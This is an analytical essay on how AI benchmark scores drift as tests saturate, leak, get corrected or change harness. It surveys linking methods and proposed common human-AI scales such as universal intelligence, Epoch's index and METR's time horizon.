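Measurement drift is a change in what a score means as the tests, the conditions or the comparison group change. To measure how much capability has risen along a successor chain, we have to compare its latest systems with its first, and every change of test makes that comparison harder.

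### Why tests need replacing

Test-makers replace a test when the best systems answer nearly every question correctly. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from version 4.2 for this reason. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had both scored about 94% on it. Such a test can still detect when a system gets worse, but it leaves little room to measure improvement.

Questions also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to public software, and many AI companies train their models on the same public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models from different companies about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one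 repair, including the line numbers, from only the problem's identification number.

OpenAI also asked engineers to check 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the hidden tests, for example, accept a repair only if it uses a function name that the problem never mentions. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, so it must have passed at least 20 of them, whether through skill, luck or earlier exposure to the problems.

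GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considers almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the test, which is about as much as the best score had risen in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI does not show that leaked answers caused the rise, but the gain is weak evidence of better programming because leaks could produce one of this size.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice on 8 July, less than five months later, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to broken tasks. An automated review classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. Some of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs, which lowers scores, and others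 accepted incomplete ones, which raises them.

OpenAI competes on these tests, so its verdict could be self-serving. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an individual's audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if all 249 faulty tasks had gone from failed to passed, they would explain only 34 of those 57 points. Copied solutions might account for some of the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

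### One test with two set-ups

The tools around a model can change its score even when the questions stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

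In the standard set-up, every company's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at four of its six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
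| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning than in the standard set-up at maximum effort. The set-up also changed the order of some rows. In the standard set-up, "none" beat "low" by a wide margin, but with OpenAI's features "low" was ahead by 1.3 points, which could be chance.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Perrier notes that a reliable measurement gives the same value each time if the thing measured has not changed. ARC-AGI-3 meets this condition only if we treat the model and its set-up together as the thing being measured.

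OpenAI had found a similar effect with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official set-up, which discarded its private reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3% when that reasoning was kept and long conversations were condensed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so Sol was about 35 points behind in the official set-up and about 10 points behind with the changes.

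Mixing the two set-ups exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like lead is about 55 points, not 92.

### Linking

If old and new systems have taken different tests, we can try to put their scores on one scale by linking the tests through shared questions or shared test-takers.

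Suppose three models take both an old test and a new one. They score 50, 60 and 70 on the old test and 10, 30 and 50 on the new one. Two points on the new test correspond to one on the old, so we can convert a new score to the old scale by halving it and adding 45. A later model that takes only the new test and scores 80 gets 85 on the old scale. This assumes that the rule still holds at 80, although none of the first three models scored above 50 on the new test.

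Comparing a long series of AI generations takes many linked tests, because each test covers a limited range of capability. If we treat the questions on a test as opponents of equal strength, we can estimate that range with the Elo formula. Scores are informative between about 5% and 95%, where the odds of a correct answer run from 1 to 19 up to 19 to 1. That is a 361-fold change in the odds, or about 1,020 rating points. If each generation gains 100 points, one test covers about ten generations, and a hundred generations require about ten tests.

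Every link adds some error. Suppose each link has a standard error of about 10 points, and the errors are independent and as often too high as too low. Some of them cancel out, so after 25 links the standard error is about √(25 × 10²) = 50 points. If every link is instead 5 points too high, nothing cancels out, and the total after 25 links is 125 points too high.

| Number of links | Standard error from independent errors of 10 | Total error from a bias of 5 |
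|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 50 | 125 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |

A bias that looks minor at one link therefore becomes the main problem after four. It is also harder to remove, because giving both tests to more models reduces random error but not the bias.

How much this matters depends on the size of the real gains. If each generation gains 100 points, the total gain after 25 links is 2,500, and a bias of 125 is only 5% of it. If each generation instead gets worse by 1 point, the same bias makes it appear to gain 4, so after 25 links the scale shows a rise of 100 points when the true change is a fall of 25.

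This kind of bias arises easily. Suppose the best current model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly on any attempt. To make a hard test, a test-maker keeps only the questions that the model got wrong, about 100 of them. The model's score on the new test is zero by construction. A successor of exactly the same ability will get about half of the questions right, so it will appear to have gained about 50 percentage points.

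### Pupils, IQ scores and thermometers

Schools face the same problem when they want to know how much pupils learn over several years. A ten-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully sit the same mathematics paper, so test-makers include some of the same questions in the papers for neighbouring grades and use them to link the papers.

Derek Briggs and Jonathan Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, built eight scales from the same reading results of pupils in Colorado. They varied the statistical model, the linking method and the way of estimating each pupil's ability. All eight scales showed growth that slowed as pupils got older, but the size of the gains depended on these choices.

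School subjects also change from grade to grade. Mathematics is mostly arithmetic for young pupils and includes much more algebra later, so a point near the top of the scale means something different from a point near the bottom. Joseph Martineau (2006) showed in *Distorting Value Added* that this shift can distort estimates of how much schools contribute to their pupils' progress. AI tests have shifted in a similar way, from single exam questions to long projects with many files.

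With IQ tests, a linked scale may not measure the same ability over time. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, which hides any general rise in scores. James Flynn uncovered the rise in *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984) by collecting 73 studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test, so their scores linked the two. People scored higher against the older norms, and he calculated a gain of 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978.

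In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) examined what such gains in test scores consist of. If a test measures the same abilities in two generations, two people with equal underlying abilities should have the same expected score on every part of the test, regardless of when they were born. Gains on the separate parts should then follow the pattern that a rise in those abilities would produce. In five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, the gains generally did not follow this pattern. The researchers concluded that the gains did not simply reflect increases in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

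If scores rise three points a decade, an average person of a century ago would score about 70 by today's norms, a level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the population was that impaired. Flynn's links may be accurate for test scores but not for intelligence.

Thermometry is the most successful case. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The earliest instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another, so they gave an ordinal scale. Numbers became useful once people had reproducible fixed points, such as the boiling point of water.

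Thermometers with different fillings agreed at the fixed points but not in between, and nobody could tell which was right without already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s Victor Regnault chose between them by checking whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied details that should not matter. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he preferred air.

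The scale then had to extend to temperatures at which ordinary thermometers fail. In 1759 mercury thermometers in St Petersburg gave readings hundreds of degrees below zero Fahrenheit because the mercury was freezing, which makes it shrink sharply. Later experiments put its freezing point close to −39 °C. Alcohol stays liquid well below that, and researchers could compare alcohol thermometers with mercury ones above −39 °C and with air thermometers both above and below it.

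The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of very hot furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. To link his scale to Fahrenheit's, he used the expansion of a piece of silver over a short range and concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's. This put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 °F. The true figure is about 1,760 °F. Wedgwood had extended his one link in a straight line far beyond the range where he had tested it. Other researchers measured high temperatures by methods including the expansion of platinum and of air, and their results increasingly agreed with each other but not with his.

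Researchers could extend the temperature scale partly because neighbouring instruments had a range where both were reliable and could be placed in the same bath at the same moment. Each new range usually had several independent methods, so a faulty one stood out. The fixed points, such as the melting point of silver, also stayed the same. AI tests sometimes overlap, since one model can take two tests, but they mostly lack independent methods and stable reference points, and models can learn the answers to a test. By Regnault's standard, a test that gives one model 62.7% or 99.9% depending on how the software handles its memory is more like a mercury thermometer than an air thermometer.

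### Distances and order

Changing the test sometimes only rescales the scores, which alters the distances between systems but keeps their order. The order can reverse when a system's new score depends on something besides its old one, such as which questions it saw in training.

Both can happen when someone corrects a test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the mathematics test's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

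Suppose system J solved 20 of those 50 problems, system K solved 25, and neither solved any of the 7 that Epoch removed. On the remaining 43, J scores 46.5% and K scores 58.1%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 11.6, but K stays ahead.

Now suppose the old answer key had also marked some correct answers wrong. On the 12 corrected problems, J gains 8 and K gains 2, so the order reverses, with J at 28 and K at 27. Real models were apparently closer to the first case. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

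Revisions of the Intelligence Index have been similar so far. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis changed how it marks answers. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, one rose by 2.7, and the same models stayed at the top. This suggests leads of one or two points on the index are too small to rely on. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on version 4.2 and tied with it on version 4.3.

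Leaks are more worrying than corrections because they help some systems more than others. A system trained after a test's release is more likely to have seen the questions, so leaks tend to favour the newer system, and this bias accumulates along a chain. Artificial Analysis has responded by giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which make up 45% of version 4.3.

Replacing a test can also hide a loss. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra was about 45 Elo points worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. That test made up 10% of version 4.3 of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 leaves out GDPval-AA, so the regression no longer counts against Astra, the newer model. The company still reports the test separately, and the replacements may well be better tests. But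 only three tests, with a combined weight of 20%, have kept both their name and their version number since 4.3.

### Running old and new systems on the same test

We can avoid linking by running the old and new systems on one test under the same conditions. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, does this for models going back to GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis and Epoch also re-score existing models when they revise a test. Astra's 53 and Sol's 47 are therefore comparable, but Astra's 53 and 57 are not.

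This works well for neighbouring generations, and it removes two sources of error because every model gets the same questions and the same marking. It doesn't remove leaks. A newer model may have seen an old test that its predecessor had not, so the comparison can be less fair than it looks. Faulty questions also remain. The Center used SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI later judged about 30% of that test to be broken.

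It is also not obvious which test conditions count as the same. If both models get a simple interface, the newer one may lose features it was trained to use. If each model gets the best available set-up, part of the measured gain comes from the software around the model. Both comparisons are useful, but a series of comparisons across several generations has to use the same one throughout.

Old models may also become unavailable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already lists that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Putting a future system on the same scale requires either access to its predecessors or test scores recorded while they were available.

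The most serious limit is the range of ability that one test can measure. AI₀ would probably score zero on a test that separates AI₉₉ from AI₁₀₀, and both later systems would get everything right on a test that suits AI₀. We could combine both sets of questions, and many in between, into one enormous test, but each system would gain points only on the questions near its own level. To add up the points, we would have to decide how much a gain on the easy questions is worth compared with a gain on the hard ones, which is the problem linking was supposed to solve.

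Humans are natural shared test-takers because their abilities change slowly compared with those of AI systems, but they would have to take each new test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that a human baseline is not very useful once a harder test replaces the one it came from.

Humans can provide the link only while they can answer some of the questions. Once a test is hard enough to distinguish two systems that are both far beyond us, every person scores close to zero. From then on, AI systems would have to take both the older and the newer tests to extend the scale. People could still check some of the results, because verifying an answer is often easier than finding it. But any bias in the links made through AI systems would add to the apparent distance between the newest systems and humans, and people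 could not detect it from human scores on the harder tests.

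## Proposed common scales for humans and AI systems

A single scale covering simple programs, humans and machines far more capable than humans would remove the need for a long chain of linked tests. Researchers have proposed several such scales, from a formula that no computer can evaluate to an index of current AI models.

### Universal intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most general proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After comparing many informal definitions, they concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with.

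In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

Universal intelligence adds up an agent's success in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

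- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and that pays out a total reward of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on an idealised computer called the reference machine.
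- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A polynomial can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the definition.

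The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than one that acts at random, and a program that also remembers its previous action scores higher still. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

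Nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. No program can calculate K for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but does not provide a test of it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore offers an approximate test. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but are unsure how they would do in complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. They also wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

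For a given reference machine, the scale is cardinal, because a difference between two scores is a difference in expected reward. But no score can exceed 1. If a person scored 0.6, no system could score twice as much, so AI++ could never be "100 times human intelligence" on this scale.

The weights also mean that better performance on difficult tasks barely raises an agent's score. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments are more complex than this, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. A machine could match humans in simple environments, be vastly better at designing drugs or computer chips, and still score only slightly higher than humans.

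### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short on one reference machine may be longer on another. The table shows two invented agents, X and Y, in three environments, and the complexity of each environment on two machines.

| Environment | Reward to X | Reward to Y | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
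| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 6 |

If these were the only environments, Y would lead 0.266 to 0.253 on machine 1, and X would lead 0.464 to 0.320 on machine 2. The agents and their rewards are the same in both cases, and no program's length changes by more than one bit from one machine to the other.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hutter later helped to show how large it can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring AIXI's score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

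1. Find the first action that AIXI takes.
2. Define an environment that pays no reward ever again after that action, and the maximum reward for ever after any other first action. A program can describe this environment, so it belongs in the sum.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and shares the remaining 0.1% among all the others.
4. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

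On this machine, any agent that always starts with the same action scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999, so the distances between agents also depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that choosing the right machine can put any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close as we like to the top of the scale. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

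The reference machine in the proof is plainly rigged. One way to try to exclude such machines is to require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that somebody still has to choose the ordinary machine. One of their rigged machines can also imitate the ordinary one with only about 10 extra bits and still make AIXI follow an arbitrary rule, unless AIXI expects the rule to earn less than 0.001. They also report that an attempt to find a natural machine from how easily all such machines imitate one another failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

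We also can't rank agents by dropping the weights and asking only whether one agent dominates another across environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is dominated when all computable environments count, because for any agent we can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does. People must therefore agree on a machine before universal intelligence can order agents at all. Once the machine is fixed, it gives a cardinal scale.

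### Item response theory and Epoch's index

Item response theory assumes that each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and it estimates both together from test results. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

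Suppose a is 1 for two tests, and model M scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The natural logarithm of M's odds of a correct answer is 0 on the first test and about −1 on the second, so the second test is about 1 unit harder. Model N has taken only the second test and scored 50%. N's ability is therefore about 1 unit above M's, and we can predict that N would score about 73% on the first test.

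Epoch AI uses this kind of model for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one number. It treats each benchmark as a single question with its own difficulty and discrimination, so models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. Epoch sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In its September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.8.

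The two anchor scores are set by convention, so the index is at best an interval scale, and only if the model behind it is right. The ratio of Astra's score to GPT-5's is therefore meaningless, but gaps between scores can be compared. The gap between GPT-5 and Astra (17 points) is larger than the gap between o1 and GPT-5 (about 8).

How much one point changes a model's score depends on the benchmark. If GPT-5 would score 50% on two hypothetical benchmarks, a model 17 points ahead of it would score 97% on one with a discrimination of 0.2 per point, but only 70% on one with a discrimination of 0.05.

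The spacing also depends on the curve in the formula. As with Elo ratings, we could replace every ability with its exponential and adjust the curve to match, and every predicted score would stay the same. Epoch calculates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This result depends on the index's spacing, so the same models might show no acceleration on a scale that compressed high scores.

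Scores also change when Epoch updates the index. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. This small change occurred because every new model and benchmark contributes to the estimates of all the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, contrast this with human testing. The human population changes slowly, so psychologists get similar estimates from one sample to the next, whereas the population of AI models changes within months. Researchers who looked for the main factors behind models' scores found different ones a few months apart.

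A single ability score also has to summarize an AI system's results on all the benchmarks. When a new system gains on some benchmarks and loses on others, its score depends on how the fitted statistical model weights them, which is mostly by how well each benchmark agrees with the rest. Other weightings are possible, and this one gives a group of similar benchmarks a large influence on the score.

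The index rates AI models but not people. We could add people by having them take many of the same benchmarks, but a score far above the human one would mean only that we should expect the model to do much better on tests of this kind. It would not measure how many times more intelligent the model is.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people need for it, not the time the AI takes. METR gives systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the results. On this curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

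Suppose that a system completes 90% of 4-hour tasks and 75% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so two doublings of the task length divide the odds by 3. Two more doublings divide them by 3 again, to 1:1. The system's time horizon is therefore 64 hours, although no task in this example was longer than 16 hours.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimates time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

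### Revisions to the time horizon

METR had enlarged its set of tasks for the new version, which changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon had been 137 minutes on the previous version, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was near one hour on both versions. GPT-5's horizon therefore rose from less than three times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to more than three and a half times, though neither model had changed.

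In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the January rate, so it has little effect on the long-term trend.

The lack of very long tasks is a more serious problem. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The example above shows why. Suppose the 75% success rate came from 20 tasks of 16 hours each, with 15 completed. The same calculation would give a horizon of 38 hours instead of 64 with one fewer success, and 171 hours with one more.

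METR's June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol vary even more. METR gave three values, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, and does not consider them robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the January rate. Any ranking of Sol against its predecessor or successor could depend on which of the three values we use.

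### Is task length a measure of ability?

Task length is on a ratio scale, but it's much less clear that a system with twice the horizon has twice the ability.

If a system makes fatal errors at a constant rate, a horizon of 10 hours means that it has a 93.3% chance of getting through any given hour without one, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. For a horizon of 20 hours, that chance must be 96.6%. The horizon has doubled, the error rate has halved, and the hourly success rate has risen by a factor of only 1.04. All three numbers describe the same improvement, and we can't infer which one is proportional to ability from the fact that time is on a ratio scale.

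The horizon also depends on the assumption about errors. If a system learned to notice and repair all its mistakes, length would no longer make tasks harder for it, and its horizon would have no finite value. A fairly small change in the system might be enough to cause this.

The task lengths also depend on which people METR times. If beginners took twice as long as experts on a 1-hour task and ten times as long on an 8-hour task, the two tasks would be 2 and 80 hours long on a beginners' scale, and the ratio between them would be 40 instead of 8. Romero and colleagues see the time horizon as a step towards units that make sense for humans, but they note that it relies on a very specific sample of people and does not measure different kinds of ability on one scale.

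This scale measures tasks by how long they take people, so humans don't have an obvious place on it. A skilled person can complete a task of any of these lengths, given the time. We could treat a working life as a landmark. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is 5,000 times METR's 16-hour limit, or about 12 doublings. That would take about 3 years if the horizon doubled every 89 days and 6.6 years if it doubled every 196 days, assuming the trend continued that long.

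A system with that horizon would be extremely useful, but every task it had completed would be one that people can do. A task that no human could ever finish has no length in human hours, so it has no place on the scale. The time horizon can show that a system does the work of many people and, combined with the system's speed, that it does the work much faster, but it can't measure how far the system exceeds us at things we cannot do.

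### General scales for separate abilities

Zhou and colleagues want scales that do not depend on which AI models exist. They defined 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much time it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with a description and three example questions for every level.

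OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might be rated 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the ratings they settled on.

The team tested 15 language models on these questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, estimated from questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. If the hardest of them were repeated 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. Adding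 another model to the study would not change its ability either.

Zhou and colleagues designed these as ratio scales. They argue that zero demand is a true zero and that a question at level 6 should be twice as demanding as one at level 3. But a human or model rater only chooses the description that best fits each question, which gives an ordinal scale. To space the levels evenly, the researchers used the rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l. About one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 100,000 a question at level 6.

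The rule supports comparing differences between levels, since each level is ten times rarer than the one below, but it does not support ratios, which depend on where the scale starts. Nearly everyone can answer a question at level 1. If we measured from there, the questions at levels 3 and 6 would be at levels 2 and 5, and the second would be 2.5 times as demanding as the first instead of twice. The researchers also suggest that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But on the logistic curves they fit, this logarithm falls by a fixed amount per level. If it falls by 1 per level, then for a model with an ability of 4 it is 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, whereas halving would give 1.

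The best evidence for the scales is that they predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each model, the researchers trained a program to make this prediction from a question's levels. They report how often the program gives a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

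| Questions to predict | Using the levels | Using a language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The levels keep more of their predictive power on unfamiliar questions, so they capture part of what makes a question hard. However, the prediction program was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data only by whether a level is above or below a threshold. If we relabelled levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 10, 11, 500 and 501, the trees could make exactly the same splits. The results therefore support the order of the levels but provide no evidence that the steps between them are equal.

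Each scale had very few good questions at level 5 or above, yet some of the models' abilities came out above 5. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half of the total weight, so an estimated ability of 6 or 7 depends partly on a value that nobody has measured. They propose adding a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10+, which would require describing tasks that hardly anyone can do.

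### Levels based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues replace the rule of thumb with an estimate of how many people can answer each question. If a proportion p of the world's population would answer correctly, the question's level is −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Each additional level makes a correct answer B times rarer, and at level 0 everyone answers correctly.

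Because no test has been given to the whole world's population, the researchers started from published results of school and reasoning tests and asked language models to adjust them for differences in age, schooling, health and other factors. To check the method, they had the models estimate the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one group, such as younger people or people in one country.

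On a set of reasoning questions, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the group's own unadjusted result. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The adjustment also made the ranking of TIMSS questions worse, since the models' estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the groups' own results correlated at about 0.83.

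Small errors in percentages matter most at the top of the scale. A question that one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 4, but an estimate 3 percentage points too high would put the proportion at about 3%, which is level 1.5. A method that works well for school questions may be useless for questions that only the best people can answer, which are the ones needed for comparisons with AI+.

The researchers also found that the base differs between abilities. For questions whose main demand is the amount of work, each level was about 32 times rarer than the one below, and for knowledge, about 5.1 times rarer. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so a question rated two levels higher was hardly more difficult for people. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher-rated questions were actually easier for people, probably because there were too few hard questions.

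These bases determine where the human range ends. In a population of 8 billion, the highest human level is the one that only one person reaches.

| Ability | Estimated base | Level that one person in 8 billion reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of work | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14.0 |

The scale stops working above this level, because if nobody can answer a question, p is zero and the formula gives infinity. A problem just beyond the best mathematician gets the same level as one that would take AI₁₀₀ to solve. The scale can therefore identify AI+ in a single ability but can't distinguish it from AI++.

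We could imagine a larger population and say that one person in 10¹⁵ could solve the problem. IQ scores already work like this at the extremes. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 corresponds to one person in about 76 billion, several times the number of people alive. But such a number comes from the tail of an assumed curve, where there are no people to check it against.

Romero and colleagues defend using humans as a standard by comparing it with using the foot as a unit. We can take the average human foot as a unit and measure other objects with it without being circular. The comparison is apt within the range that people cover, but less so beyond it. We can measure a mountain in feet by laying a ruler end to end, but we have no way to add one person's reasoning to another's to define a level that neither of them reaches.

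### Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison

All these scales compare what systems can do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone does not show intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

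To be compared fairly, two systems must be tested on the same range of tasks, start from comparable built-in knowledge and have comparable amounts of practice, or else the measure must correct for the differences. To compare machines with people, Chollet recommended tasks that need only what humans know from early childhood, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. He designed the first ARC test on this principle.

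None of the other proposals fully meets these conditions. The models METR tests may have read most of the public code on the internet, while the people it times have not. Zhou and colleagues' scale for unusual questions comes closer, because a model is less likely to have seen such questions in training. In Chollet's view, universal intelligence has a different problem. It covers every computable environment, while human intelligence is specialised for the kinds of task humans face.

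Chollet's conditions could also reverse the order of a successor chain. Suppose a new model trains on ten times as much data as its predecessor and learns twice as many new skills. It is more capable, but it has learned only a fifth as much per unit of data. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense does not depend on this efficiency, because a machine that can design better machines can do so regardless of how much training data it needed. Chollet's measure is better suited to assessing how a system will handle tasks unlike anything in its training.

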